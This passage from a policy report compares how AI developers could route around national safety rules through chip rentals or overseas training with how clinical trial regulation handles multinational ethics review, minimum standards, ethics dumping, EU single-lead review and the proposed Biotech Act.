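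The bureau also anticipated some ways around the rule. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a customer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the training of a large model across connected sites. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on a Chinese customer years after it bought the chips. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

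The United States can enforce this abroad because the most advanced chips depend on American technology, which gives it influence few other governments have. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on their chip supply.

The invented company has its headquarters in California, so the rule does not restrict its use of the Gulf data centre. The rule also does not require any customer to train its models safely. But a government could use the same approach to promote safety, by licensing chips only for data centres whose largest customers publish and follow a safety framework.

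### Do developers move because of safety rules?

Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a game with several steps between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or extends its law to conduct abroad. Companies that still find the rules too costly can leave the market. The recent American rule on remote access fits this pattern. The United States restricted chips, companies rented them abroad, and the government extended its controls to the rentals.

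The model also explains why governments do not always take the last step. In a longer article, *AI regulation*, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) argue that governments have to weigh the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, in which rules differ so much that companies need separate products for each market. Pursuing every evasion may leave a country with fewer products, but tolerating evasion leaves its citizens less protected. They expect governments to insist on their own rules where the stakes are highest, for example over computing and training data, and to cooperate elsewhere.

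The model describes incentives, but there is little evidence of what developers have done. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that looser American policy may encourage companies to move to the United States, but like Marwala, they name no developer that has moved because of safety rules. Neither work tried to count relocations, so some may have happened. Threats to leave are easier to find. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

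It is also hard to tell why a company trains abroad. A company that trains in the Gulf may want cheap electricity, local investment or faster planning permission, and weaker safety rules might only be a side benefit. In the Getty case, Stability AI, a British company, was not shown to have trained its model in Britain, but nothing in the ruling suggests that it trained abroad to escape British law.

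The clearest cases of avoidance are companies delaying products in Europe and customers renting American chips through third countries. The delays keep European users from getting a model but do not move its development. The US government thought the rentals important enough to need a new rule, but those customers were avoiding export controls, not safety requirements. The most expensive duties under the new safety laws are recent or have yet to take effect, so companies have had little time to react.

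### Regulating the company instead of the model

Several of these gaps exist because a law depends on an event such as a model's release. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the company as a whole instead in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under their proposal, the law would apply to a company based on a feature of its business, such as how much it spends on AI research, and the company's duties would cover its activities generally.

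This would make most of the routes above pointless for the invented company, because its duties would be the same whether it released the model or kept it in New York, and whether it trained in California or the Gulf. The state laws already partly take this approach by using a revenue threshold, but that threshold matters only for developers that have also trained a large enough model.

Kwon and Casper suggest a different change, making duties depend on what a system does. A law could apply once a company relies on a system for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Regulators would again need the company to tell them how it used the system. A limit on an internal model's total computing would be easier to check, but it might catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

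Regulating companies would also create loopholes. A small firm could build a dangerous model cheaply and stay below a spending threshold. A large one could stay below it by dividing its work among subsidiaries, unless the law counted the whole corporate group, as the American chip rule does by taking the ultimate parent into account. A company could also move its headquarters, though that is harder than renting a different data centre.

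The approach would also favour jurisdictions where developers are based. California can inspect the records of a company based there and fine it, whatever the company does abroad. South Korea and the EU would still have little power over a foreign developer that kept its model internal or never entered their markets.

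## How do clinical trials apply the strictest standard?

Medical researchers had to deal with several countries' rules long before AI developers did. Their closest equivalent to adopting the strictest standard is a minimum set of protections that every trial must provide wherever it runs, with stricter local rules applying on top. Drug regulators refuse data from trials that don't meet this minimum, and public funders refuse to pay for those trials, which removes much of the advantage of moving a trial to a country with weak laws. But the minimum works only if someone can check what happens at the hospital, and people disagree about how strict it should be.

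### What separate national approval costs

*Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* (Tridente, Holloway and colleagues, 2019) describes how separate national approval worked for GenOSept, an EU-funded study of whether genes affect survival from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. GenOSept tested no drug. Staff in 160 intensive care units in 18 countries recruited 2,257 patients, many of them too ill to consent, and took blood samples. Every ethics committee received the same study plan, so any differences in their decisions had to come from the committees or the national laws.

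The median wait for a decision was six weeks. Nine countries decided within a month, but six took half a year or longer. Hungary took 24 months, including a rejection and an appeal, and by then it was too late to recruit patients there. Portugal refused within a month, mainly because one partner was a university spin-off company and the reviewers feared commercial use of patients' tissue and genetic data. Austria accepted only patients who were well enough to consent. In Germany, Israel and Italy, committees at different hospitals disagreed. Fourteen of the 22 Italian units that wanted to take part got approval.

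Tridente and colleagues calculated that the nine slower countries lost a total of 74 months of recruitment, which is the sum of their waiting times. Hungary accounts for almost a third of it. The total is slightly too high, because even a quick committee needs some time. Allowing each country one month would reduce it to 65 months. Countries with a single national or regional committee took a median of one month and the others took two, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

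The paper argues that such variation burdens researchers without giving participants more protection. But the survey measured waiting times and decisions, not harm to patients. Portugal's reviewers might reply that keeping genetic data away from a company did protect participants.

Drug and vaccine trials also need permission from a government authority. *National Differences in Requirements for Ethical and Competent Authority Approval* (van Doorn, Hak and Wilffert, 2015) uses a mid-stage vaccine trial in five countries as its example. All five had adopted the same EU directive, a type of law that sets a goal and lets each country write its own rules for reaching it.

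| | Finland | Hungary | Netherlands | Norway | Slovenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee's deadline | 60 days | 42 days | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Government authority's deadline | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Main language for the ethics committee | Finnish or Swedish | English | English | Norwegian | English or Slovene |
| How to apply to the ethics committee | By mail | Three CD-ROMs | CD-ROM and signed paper forms | Web portal | By mail |

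Many of these differences were only administrative, but some affected what the reviewers examined. Hungary's ethics committee had to consider whether a placebo group was justified, which the directive did not require, but it did not consider compensation for injured participants, which the directive listed among the subjects for review. To meet the highest standard on every point, a sponsor (the company or institution responsible for a trial) would have to combine rules from several countries rather than just choose the strictest one. The EU has since replaced the directive with a regulation under which countries share part of the review.

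### Rules that apply wherever a trial runs

The best-known minimum standard is the Declaration of Helsinki, a set of ethical principles adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024 by the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations. Under the Declaration, no national or international requirement should reduce or remove the protections it gives participants. DGHO, the German cancer-medicine society, compared the two latest versions and found that this clause was already in the 2013 text. The 2024 revision extended physicians' duty to consider the relevant norms to other researchers.

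The Declaration has no legal force of its own. The 1989 version described its standards as "only a guide to physicians all over the world". It matters in practice when a government, funder or ethics committee makes it a condition. Slovenia, for example, required the investigator and the head of the institution to declare that they would follow it.

American public funding sets a firmer minimum standard. The Common Rule, which most US agencies apply to the research on people that they fund, covers work abroad as well as at home. According to the Social Security Administration's *To what does this policy apply?*, the rule also leaves in force any foreign law that gives participants additional protection. If an American agency paid for a trial in Kenya, the researchers would have to follow the American rules and any stricter Kenyan ones.

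The Common Rule lets the head of an agency accept a foreign institution's procedures in place of the American ones if they protect participants at least as well. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which funds much of the country's medical research, has been reluctant to use this power. HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2006) stated that the department had not yet found any other procedures equivalent. A foreign hospital whose own standard did not require a yearly review of each study therefore had to arrange one. HHS last reviewed its web page on equivalent protections in March 2026, and the page lists nothing newer than the 2006 notice.

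Other agencies could be more flexible. According to HHS's *Report of the Equivalent Protections*, the US Agency for International Development asked whether a foreign system's protection was "for all practical purposes the same", even if details such as committee membership differed. The consumer group Public Citizen opposed wider use of the exception, arguing that it would lower ethical standards just as more research was moving to developing countries with weak oversight.

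The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, sets minimum standards for the trial data it accepts. A company can test a drug abroad without the FDA's permission, then submit the results when it applies to sell the drug to Americans. Until 2008, the FDA's rule for such trials came very close to adopting the strictest standard. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign clinical studies not conducted under an IND* (2001) required researchers to follow the 1989 Declaration of Helsinki or the law of the country where the trial took place, whichever gave participants greater protection. (An IND is the FDA's permission to test a new drug on people.) A sponsor that relied on local law had to explain how that law gave greater protection.

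The FDA's *Human Subject Protection; Foreign Clinical Studies* (2008) replaced that test with good clinical practice, a standard for running trials so that the results are credible and participants' rights, safety and well-being are protected. An independent ethics committee must approve the trial in advance and keep reviewing it, and participants must normally give informed consent. The sponsor must tell the FDA how researchers obtained consent, any incentives they offered participants and how it monitored the trial. The FDA must be able to inspect the site if it considers this necessary.

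The agency said it made the change because good clinical practice covered data quality and the division of responsibilities in more detail, and because the World Medical Association could revise the Declaration at any time in ways that might contradict American law. Critics replied that the Declaration came from doctors' associations in 82 countries, whereas regulators and drug companies from the United States, the EU and Japan had produced the main guideline on good clinical practice. Some proposed requiring both standards, but the FDA refused. It kept the older "greater protection" test for medical devices until 2018.

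The new rule also dropped the reference to local law. Some critics feared that the FDA could now accept data from trials that broke the host country's rules. The FDA answered that sponsors still had to obey those rules and that the host country could refuse or stop a trial. Stricter local protections therefore remain in force, but the host country is mainly responsible for enforcing them.

Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, instead requires applicants who plan work outside the EU to confirm that an EU member state would have allowed the same activity. This prevents the programme from funding research abroad that is illegal throughout the EU. But the condition refers to "a Member State", so an activity meets it if just one of the 27 allows it, even if stricter states prohibit it. Applicants must also assess the ethical issues in their own proposal, and the European Commission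 can send serious cases to independent experts.

Governments can lower minimum standards as well as raise them. In *The EU Biotech Act must safeguard ethical standards for clinical trials*, the World Medical Association and a group representing European doctors warned that the EU's efforts to attract more trials could weaken ethical oversight.

### The dispute over AZT and placebos

In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about what the strictest standard required in some of the world's poorest countries. In 1994, a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug AZT could cut mother-to-baby transmission of HIV from roughly 25% to 8%. Women took it during pregnancy and received it through a drip during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. The drug alone cost about $800 for each mother and child, far more than most African health services could afford. Many African women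 also saw a doctor too late in pregnancy to complete the course.

Researchers therefore began testing shorter, cheaper courses, mostly by comparing them with a placebo. In a 1997 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen examined 16 trials in developing countries. In 15 of them, some or all of the women received no drug against HIV. The US government funded nine of the 15.

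Lurie and Wolfe argued that these trials were unethical because researchers knew that AZT worked and that some babies in the placebo groups would become infected unnecessarily. No ethics committee in the United States would have approved such a trial there. The 1989 Declaration appeared to support them, because it said that every patient, including those in a control group, should be assured of "the best proven diagnostic and therapeutic method". They also thought researchers did not need a placebo because they could compare a short course of AZT with the full one, as a team led from Harvard was already doing in Thailand.

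The heads of the two American agencies involved, Harold Varmus and David Satcher, defended the trials. They argued that women in these countries would not have received AZT outside a trial, so the placebo group was no worse off for joining one. Local health ministries needed to know whether a course they could afford was better than nothing, and a comparison with the full course might show only that the short one was less effective. Varmus and Satcher also quoted a Ugandan researcher, Edward Mbidde, who said that these were Ugandan studies, carried out by Ugandans for the good of their own people. Local committees had approved the trials, and on this view an American veto would have overruled the countries that stood to benefit.

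The first results did not settle the argument. In 1998 a placebo-controlled trial in Thailand found that a short course of AZT given from late pregnancy halved transmission, from about 19% to 9%. The funders then stopped using placebos in similar trials. Two years later the Harvard team reported its comparison of AZT courses. The team had dropped the shortest course early because about 10% of the babies became infected, compared with 4% for the longest. The Harvard trial produced useful results without a placebo, but it needed more than 1,400 women, over three times as many as the placebo trial, and could not directly compare the short course with no treatment.

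The rule of "whichever gives greater protection" could not resolve this dispute. If "best proven" means the best treatment anywhere in the world, participants are better protected, but some trials that could help poor countries become harder to run. If it means the best treatment available locally, sponsors owe participants less in poorer countries, which would give them a reason to run trials there. Critics were mainly concerned with the women and babies in the trials, and defenders with the much larger number who might later receive a cheaper treatment.

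The World Medical Association adopted the stricter reading in 2000. Under its revised Declaration, researchers should test new treatments against the best current ones, but could use a placebo where no proven treatment existed. The FDA objected that this conflicted with the American legal standard for trial design. According to FDA Law Blog's *Fighting Back Against “The Constant Gardener” Perception* (2008), the limits on placebos were among the reasons the agency never adopted the later versions. The association has since relaxed the rule, and the current Declaration permits placebos when there are compelling scientific reasons and participants would not face additional risks of serious or irreversible harm.

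### Ethics dumping

The AZT trials addressed a problem that was worst in the countries where they took place. Ethics dumping is harder to defend. It means carrying out research in a place with weaker protection when the sponsor's own country would not allow it. This is a form of regulatory arbitrage in which the participants bear the risks.

From the late 1990s, the US National Cancer Institute and the Gates Foundation funded three large and disputed trials of simple cervical cancer screening methods in India. To measure how many lives screening saved, researchers compared women who were offered it with 138,624 who were not. By 2014, at least 254 women in the unscreened groups had died of cervical cancer, according to Eric Suba, an American pathologist who campaigned against the trials. American women had been screened routinely for decades, so a trial that left a large group unscreened would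 have been unacceptable in the United States.

The researchers argued that India had no national screening programme and that the women in the control groups received the usual care. The Mumbai trial found that a cheap visual examination by trained health workers cut deaths from the disease by 31%, which was valuable evidence for countries that could not afford laboratory tests. But the US office that oversees research ethics concluded that the Mumbai researchers had not told women enough for them to give informed consent. The Common Rule's minimum protections applied to that trial because the US government paid for it, but participants did not fully receive them.

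European researchers developed the TRUST Code, published in 2018, in response to cases of this kind. Their EU-funded project also consulted research participants, including sex workers in Nairobi and the San people of southern Africa. Under the code, researchers should get approval from an ethics committee in the host country wherever one exists, even if a committee at home has already approved the study. Local people should help decide what the research is for and share in its benefits. Where the host country has weaker rules on animal welfare or environmental protection, researchers should follow their home country's higher standard.

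The TRUST Code therefore combines the strictest standard with a local veto. The veto matters because a committee in London or Washington may not know, for instance, that taking part in a study could expose someone to arrest or stigma. The code has no inspectors or penalties of its own. The European Commission applies it to the research it funds, but a company that pays for its own trial can ignore it.

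### When regulators cannot check the site

More of the evidence for new medicines now comes from countries where Western regulators have limited access. *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas*, an article in Public Citizen's newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, cites research showing that China's share of the world's drug-development programmes rose from 8% in 2015 to 32% in 2024, while the American share fell from 48% to 37%.

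The FDA has extra conditions for approving a drug based only on foreign data. Under *Foreign data* (2006), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the results must apply to American patients and medical practice, and the investigators must be of recognised competence. If the FDA thinks an inspection is necessary, it must be able to validate the data on site or in another appropriate way. The rule was still in force in 2025.

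These conditions can block a drug even when nobody has shown that participants were mistreated. BioPharm International's *FDA Nixes Approvals Based Only on Foreign Data* describes the FDA's objections to Tyvyt, a cancer drug whose sponsors relied on a trial run only in China. The FDA said the trial did not reflect the racial diversity of the US population. The sponsors replied that they had followed international guidelines meant to spare companies from repeating trials in each country.

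The EU also requires foreign trials to follow ethical principles equivalent to its own, but it has been more willing to accept results from a single country. In 2024 it approved sugemalimab, a similar drug for lung cancer, after a main trial run entirely in China. Two regulators can therefore set much the same minimum ethical standards and still disagree about whether the evidence is relevant to their patients.

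Regulators have a harder time finding out whether a hospital followed the rules. In a 2026 commentary quoted by Worst Pills, Best Pills, four senior FDA officials wrote that trial audits had found invented participants, falsified laboratory results and concealed side effects. They were particularly worried about early trials in places where human rights abuses made it doubtful that people had consented freely. A signed consent form may not show whether the person was free to refuse.

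Foreign inspectors need the host country's permission to enter a hospital, just as they do to enter the Gulf data centre. In *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (2026), the House Select Committee on the CCP publicised one reported refusal. The committee investigates the Chinese Communist Party and is not neutral, but the legal problem would be the same in any country that kept inspectors out.

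A floor closes the most obvious loophole. A sponsor cannot openly skip ethical review or consent in a country that doesn't require them, then use the trial to get a drug approved in the United States. It also cannot take American or European public money and follow only the weaker local rules. But a sponsor can still gain from running a trial in a country with strict laws and poor enforcement, because its paperwork may satisfy a distant regulator even if the hospital ignored the rules.

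The FDA can reject data from a site it cannot inspect, which gives companies a reason to choose hospitals that will let inspectors in. But the FDA rejects the data only after participants have taken the drug. While a foreign trial is running without the FDA's permission, usually only the host country can order it to stop. A sponsor that uses its own money and plans to sell the drug only in the host country may never have to meet American or European minimum standards.

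## What happens when one country or committee reviews a trial for all?

Having one country or committee review a trial for all sites avoids repeated work, but the two best-known examples in medicine do this only partly. In the EU, one country leads the scientific review of a multinational drug trial. The other countries still check their own hospitals and consent forms, and their ethics committees can block the trial in their country. The system is also slow, and the EU is debating a reform that would give the lead country more influence. In the United States, one ethics committee can approve a publicly funded study for every American site, but not for sites abroad.

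### One application, two reviews

The EU Clinical Trials Regulation took effect on 31 January 2022 and became compulsory for new drug trials a year later. It replaced the directive under which Hungary asked for applications on CD-ROM and Slovenia asked for them by post. The regulation also covers Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which together with the EU make up the European Economic Area (EEA).

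Suppose a company wants to test a heart drug in Belgium, Italy and Poland. It files one application through a shared online portal and proposes one of the three countries, say Belgium, to lead the review as the reporting Member State. Italy or Poland can volunteer instead. If several countries want to lead, or none does, the three must agree on one. If they can't agree, Belgium leads the review because the company proposed it.

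Belgium first checks that the application is complete. The review then has two parts, which run at the same time. Part I is the scientific review, which covers whether the expected benefits justify the risks, whether the drug is properly made, and whether doctors will have the information they need. Belgium drafts a report within 26 days, and Italy and Poland have 12 days to comment. Belgium then has 7 days to finish the report and must record how it dealt with their comments.

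Each country carries out Part II for its own territory. Italy, for example, checks the Italian consent forms, the payments to participants, the insurance, and whether the Italian doctors and hospitals are suitable. Each country then issues a single decision covering both parts.

| Stage | Who acts | Maximum time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the application, including time to fill gaps | Lead country and company | 25 days |
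| Part I and Part II, in parallel | Lead country for Part I, every country for Part II | 45 days |
| Extra time if reviewers have questions | Company, then reviewers | 31 days |
| Decision | Every country | 5 days |
| Total | | 106 days |

Reviewing a complete application that raises no questions takes at most 60 days. The lead can add 50 days to consult experts if the trial involves gene or cell therapies or some other biotechnology medicines.

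### When a country can still refuse

The lead's conclusion on Part I carries more weight when it is negative. If Belgium finds the science unacceptable, Italy and Poland must refuse the trial too. If Belgium approves it, they must accept that conclusion unless one of three exceptions applies:

- Participants would receive worse treatment than patients normally get in that country.
- National law restricts that kind of product, such as a drug made from certain human cells or one used for abortion.
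- The country raised a concern about participants' safety or the reliability of the data during the joint review, and still holds it.

The first exception concerns the question that divided researchers over AZT. If the comparison group would get an older heart drug than Italian patients normally receive, Italy can refuse the trial even though it is acceptable in Poland. A country where ordinary care is worse has less reason to object, so participants' protection still depends partly on where they live.

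A country that disagrees with the lead must give detailed reasons to the company, the European Commission and the other countries. A country can also refuse the trial because of problems in Part II, such as a hospital without the right equipment. If a country misses its deadline, the lead's conclusion on Part I counts as its decision. After approval, each country can still suspend or stop the trial on its own territory.

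Ethics committees have a wider power to refuse. The regulation lets each country decide which committee reviews a trial and whether it reviews Part I, Part II or both. A country must refuse the trial if a committee issues a negative opinion that is valid for the whole country under national law. The regulation does not limit the grounds for such an opinion. A Polish committee could therefore keep the trial out of Poland because it thought the risks too high, even if the Polish drug regulator had no grounds to reject Belgium's conclusion.

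### Slow approvals and differing committees

Decisions on multinational trials in the EU take an average of 113 days, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), while most competing regions decide within 60 days. The EU average exceeds the standard maximum, perhaps partly because of the extra 50 days allowed for advanced therapies.

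The comparison may make Europe look worse than it is. The 60 days apply to applications that have passed the completeness check, and it is unclear whether the European average is counted from the same point. According to a working paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, approval times in different countries are not directly comparable. *A fast-track approach for the authorization of multinational clinical trials* (2025), from Germany's drug regulator BfArM, adds that European timelines include ethics opinions from all the countries involved, unlike those elsewhere.

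Approval is only one cause of delay. In early 2026, 40.5% of trials were recruiting within 200 days of applying, against a target of 66% by 2030, according to the law firm Walder Wyss' *European Medicines Agency* (2026). A review that used all 106 days would leave 94 of the 200 days for contracts, staff training and finding the first patient. Hospitals are also slow to start trials once they have permission, according to an industry study covered in Redacción Médica's *La industria farmacéutica ve en la Ley de Biotecnología una palanca* (2026).

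Committees still work differently from country to country. Wierzbicka, Zabrodsky and colleagues (2026), in *Bioethics committee approvals in multicentre laryngology research across Europe*, brought together throat specialists to compare 12 countries (ten in the EU, plus Britain and Turkey). The specialists found that the countries agreed closely on the main principles, such as independent review before a study starts and written consent, but much less on whether one approval was enough for a study at several hospitals.

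In France and Britain, one committee's approval covers the whole country. Belgium asks each institution's committee to validate the study, and Germany combines one main application with checks at the other sites. In the Netherlands, each hospital must also declare that it is suitable. French committees charge nothing, while German ones can charge up to €5,000.

These findings come from a panel's knowledge and a legal review, so they do not measure how often committees reach different decisions. They also cover medical research in general, much of which falls outside the regulation because it does not test a medicine. GenOSept, the sepsis study that waited 24 months for Hungary, took only blood samples, so a similar study today would still have to go through each country's system separately.

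### Has slow review cost Europe its trials?

Europe's share of the world's clinical trials has roughly halved, whether one counts all trials or only those with commercial sponsors. The figures for all trials come from the European Commission's *Update on Clinical trials/Biotech Act* (2026), and those for commercial trials from its 2025 proposal.

| | EEA, 2013 | EEA, 2023 | China, 2013 | China, 2023 |
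|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clinical trials | 18% | 9% | Under 10% | Nearly 30% |
| Commercial trials only | 22% | 12% | 5% | 18% |

The regulation is not to blame for most of this fall, because it applied only in the last two of those years, and companies could still use the old system for new trials in the first of those two years. If slow approval drove trials away, most of the damage happened under the directive, when every country reviewed separately.

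Europe's share can also fall without a drop in its number of trials if the worldwide total grows, as it did substantially over the decade. If the total had doubled, Europe could have run as many trials in 2023 as in 2013 and its share would still have dropped from 18% to 9%. Much of the change reflects the growth of research in China.

According to the Commission's proposal, American biotechnology start-ups also received about nine times as much late-stage funding as European ones, and a company may prefer to run trials near its investors and its largest market. Approval times may still matter, but faster reviews alone probably won't restore Europe's earlier share of trials.

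### The proposed Biotech Act

In December 2025 the Commission proposed the European Biotech Act, which would amend the Clinical Trials Regulation. It would cut the maximum time for approving a multinational trial from 106 days to 75, including time for questions. The health commissioner, Olivér Várhelyi, hopes for an average of 47 to 50 days, according to Science|Business' *First part of the long-awaited Biotech Act*.

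The time-saving measures listed in the Commission's 2026 update include a timetable built from seven-day steps and an end to the extra 50 days for advanced therapies. Companies could file one set of core documents for all trials of the same medicine. Countries would also rely more on the reporting Member State, and the review would pool the comments of national ethics committees.

The Commission expects the changes to bring 10% to 30% more trials to the EU. It based this estimate on surveys of companies, academics and governments, and on simplified assumptions. Companies have an interest in predicting large benefits from lighter rules. Even a 30% increase would raise Europe's share only modestly, from 9% in 2023 to about 11%, if the number of trials elsewhere stayed the same.

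The consultancy Copenhagen Economics was more optimistic in an analysis for the European drug industry's trade association. It found that the reform would make European approval times competitive with those of the United States and China, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Sperimentazioni cliniche. Con il Biotech Act autorizzazioni in 75 giorni* (2026).

The European Parliament's draft report on the proposal goes further by adding an optional route through the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU body that already evaluates many new medicines for sale, with one binding ethics opinion. This would come much closer to full lead-site approval than anything in the current regulation, because a national committee could presumably no longer keep a trial that used this route out of its country.

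As of early December 2026, the reform had not become law. The Commission published its supporting analysis, *European Biotech Act* (2026), only in May, five months after the proposal. In June, ministers agreed a position on a companion directive about organs and genetically modified microbes, but held only a first debate on the regulation containing the trial rules (Agence Europe, *EU Council adopts position on European Biotech Directive*). A Council of the EU agenda (2026) shows that officials planned to go through the trial rules article by article in July.

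Members of the European Parliament proposed many changes to the draft report, and the batch in the Parliament's *Amendments 603* ends at number 857. Neither the Parliament nor the Council appears to have settled its position on the regulation. Once both have, they would still have to agree on a common text, so the 75-day limit and the EMA route could both change.

### Testing a faster review

National regulators and ethics committees began testing a faster timetable before the new law was in place. Their pilot, FAST-EU, started on 30 January 2026 and should run for a year, according to the Irish regulator HPRA's page *FAST-EU*. Its target is 70 days from application to final decision, including the time a company takes to answer questions. The pilot operates under the existing regulation, so its speed depends on cooperation rather than new legal powers.

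Reviewers save time by checking that an application is complete while they assess it. Lunzer (2026) explains in *Update on FAST-EU* that they also separate the global scientific questions in Part I from those that matter to particular countries. *FAST-EU*, a summary by the Norwegian regulator DMP, describes a stronger role for the lead country and ethics opinions harmonised across participating countries.

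The first results were encouraging but limited. By May, companies had asked to enter 68 trials, the organisers had accepted 15, and three had finished, according to *FAST-EU* (2026) by AGES, the Austrian agency that helped design the pilot. AGES states in one place that all three met the 70-day target and in another that they "met or come close to" it.

In *Facilitating and Accelerating Strategic Clinical Trials in the EU*, Strasser (2026) gives a later count of 83 requests, 19 accepted trials and seven completed reviews, but does not say how long the reviews took. The trials involved between two and 22 countries, averaging 8.4. The pilot was therefore not limited to simpler trials in two or three countries.

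It was also selective in that companies had to have their applications ready before they asked for a place, and the organisers took about four trials a month. Regulators could give these few trials more attention than they could give every application. If all multinational trials moved to the faster timetable, the same staff would have to keep up with many more of them, including those from slower companies.

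### What ethics committees and doctors want changed

The main European networks of ethics committees and doctors broadly support the reform. In EUREC, CPME and CIOMS's *Biotech Act Proposal* (2026), they welcomed closer coordination between regulators and ethics committees, and a clause requiring governments to give both enough resources. They stressed that the committees need those resources to meet the reform's requirements. Committees must have enough staff to review trials faster and take part in more joint assessments.

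The three groups also worried about trials run by universities and small companies. A large drug company has a department that can answer a regulator's questions within days, but in a university hospital the job may fall to a doctor with a full list of patients. If that doctor misses the deadline, the application can fail even though the trial is sound. The groups therefore asked that these sponsors get more time, or more money to help them meet the shorter deadlines.

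This could weaken one of the main arguments for a single review, that it makes multinational research easier for everyone. Commercial sponsors would gain most from the speed, while academic researchers might find the new system harder to use than the old one. The groups noted that earlier EU trial reforms had caused problems for academic research.

They objected to treating speed as an aim in itself and to clauses that would limit countries' power to add their own data-protection safeguards. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, warned more broadly in *European Biotech Act and accompanying Directive on genetically modified micro-organisms* that simplification must not become deregulation. But it also wanted ethics committees to coordinate better.

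### The American single-committee rule

Separate review can be wasteful even when every site is in the same country. In a 2006 article, Lee Green and colleagues described sending one low-risk study of medical practice to the ethics committees of 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One committee exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. Some committees asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants.

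The United States responded by requiring a single IRB for many studies. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, introduced the requirement in January 2018 for studies that follow the same plan at several American sites. Since January 2020, the Common Rule has extended it to most federally funded research that involves more than one American institution. Each participating hospital agrees in writing to rely on the chosen committee, but still has to check that its own staff and facilities are suitable.

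The requirement does not apply if another law, including Native American tribal law, requires more than one committee to review a study, or if the funding agency decides that a single review would be inappropriate. The Common Rule does not cover trials that companies pay for themselves, although many companies choose to use one central committee. In 2022, the FDA proposed a similar requirement for the trials it regulates.

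Wierzbicka and colleagues write that the NIH requires a single IRB for all its multicentre studies, but the requirement doesn't extend beyond the United States. The Common Rule applies it only to the part of a study that takes place there. If the NIH funded a trial at 20 American hospitals and one in Kenya, a single American committee could approve it for the 20 hospitals, but the Kenyan hospital would need its own review.

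The single-IRB rule has this limit because the US government imposes it as a condition of funding. The government can require an American university that takes a grant to accept another university's review, but it cannot exempt a Kenyan hospital from a Kenyan law requiring approval by a Kenyan committee. A foreign committee may also know about local risks that an American one would miss, which is why the TRUST Code requires local approval. The single-IRB rule therefore solves the problem of repeated review only within one legal system.

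The best-known study of time and cost, published by Todd Wagner and colleagues in 2010, examined an older scheme, a central committee that the National Cancer Institute had set up for large cancer trials. Hospitals that used it got approval about 34 days sooner, and their research staff spent about six fewer hours on each initial review. This saved an estimated $717 per review. But the committee cost $161,000 a month to run, about $55,000 more than it saved.

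The researchers thought the savings would have been larger if hospitals had used the central committee as intended. They compared hospitals that had chosen to join with hospitals that had not, so other differences between the two groups may explain some of the difference in speed. They did not compare the quality of central and local reviews. Their figures may not apply to today's requirement, under which a university without a permanent central committee may have to review a study for dozens of other institutions.

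### Can a sponsor choose an easy reviewer?

A sponsor in the EU has a reason and an opportunity to seek a lenient lead country. A negative conclusion from the lead on Part I ends the application in every country, and the other countries have only limited grounds to object to a positive one. The sponsor proposes the lead and gets its choice if the countries cannot agree on another. It can also withdraw an application that is going badly and submit a new one with a different lead, but it must explain why it withdrew and show what it has changed.

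A sponsor's choice of countries can matter as much as its choice of lead. Only the countries where the trial will take place join the review, so a sponsor could begin with a few that it expects to be sympathetic, then add others once it has an approval. The countries added later keep the same three exceptions, but they receive the lead's finished scientific assessment without having had a chance to influence it.

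Other safeguards make this less useful than it sounds. The countries that take part from the start see the lead's draft and can refuse the trial over safety concerns they raised, and their ethics committees can refuse it too. A sponsor that wants patients in 15 countries gains little from a careless lead if several of the others object.

Countries compete to lead reviews, at least on speed. According to the British life-sciences network One Nucleus, Belgium offers to assess some early and mid-stage multinational trials within 35 days, or 79 if reviewers need more information, provided it is the lead and the other countries agree. *Fast-track trial approval*, in European Biotechnology, reports that France, Spain and Germany have also introduced fast tracks. Governments have reasons to attract trials, which bring jobs and give patients early access to new drugs.

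Approval times and numbers of trials cannot show whether sponsors seek lenient regulators. A regulator may be fast because it has more staff or better procedures, and a sponsor may choose a lead because its scientists know the disease well or because the main hospital is there. To find out whether sponsors seek leniency, researchers would have to compare how often different leads refuse similar trials, what changes they demand, and whether sponsors move towards the ones that demand least.

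FAST-EU gives sponsors less choice of lead country, because its organisers confirm the final lead when they accept a trial. The 19 trials in Strasser's count had 17 different lead countries. This spreads the work and makes it harder for one country to become the usual choice, but it is weak evidence of how sponsors choose under the ordinary rules. If the Biotech Act makes other countries rely more on the lead, the method of choosing it will matter more.

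Clearer evidence that a determined sponsor can find a weak ethics committee comes from the United States. In 2009, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented a medical device company and a study of a gel that surgeons would pour into patients' abdomens. Two commercial committees rejected the study as unsafe, but a third approved it unanimously. The test showed that a sponsor could get approval by trying several committees, but it did not measure how often real companies did this.

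The FDA had earlier considered making sponsors tell a committee about any previous reviews of the same study, but dropped the idea in 2006 after comments suggested that the practice was rare. For federally funded research under the single-IRB rule, either the funding agency names the committee or the lead institution proposes one, subject to the agency's acceptance. In France, researchers can't choose, because a national platform assigns each study at random to one of 39 committees.

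## When do ethics committees and regulators accept each other's approvals?

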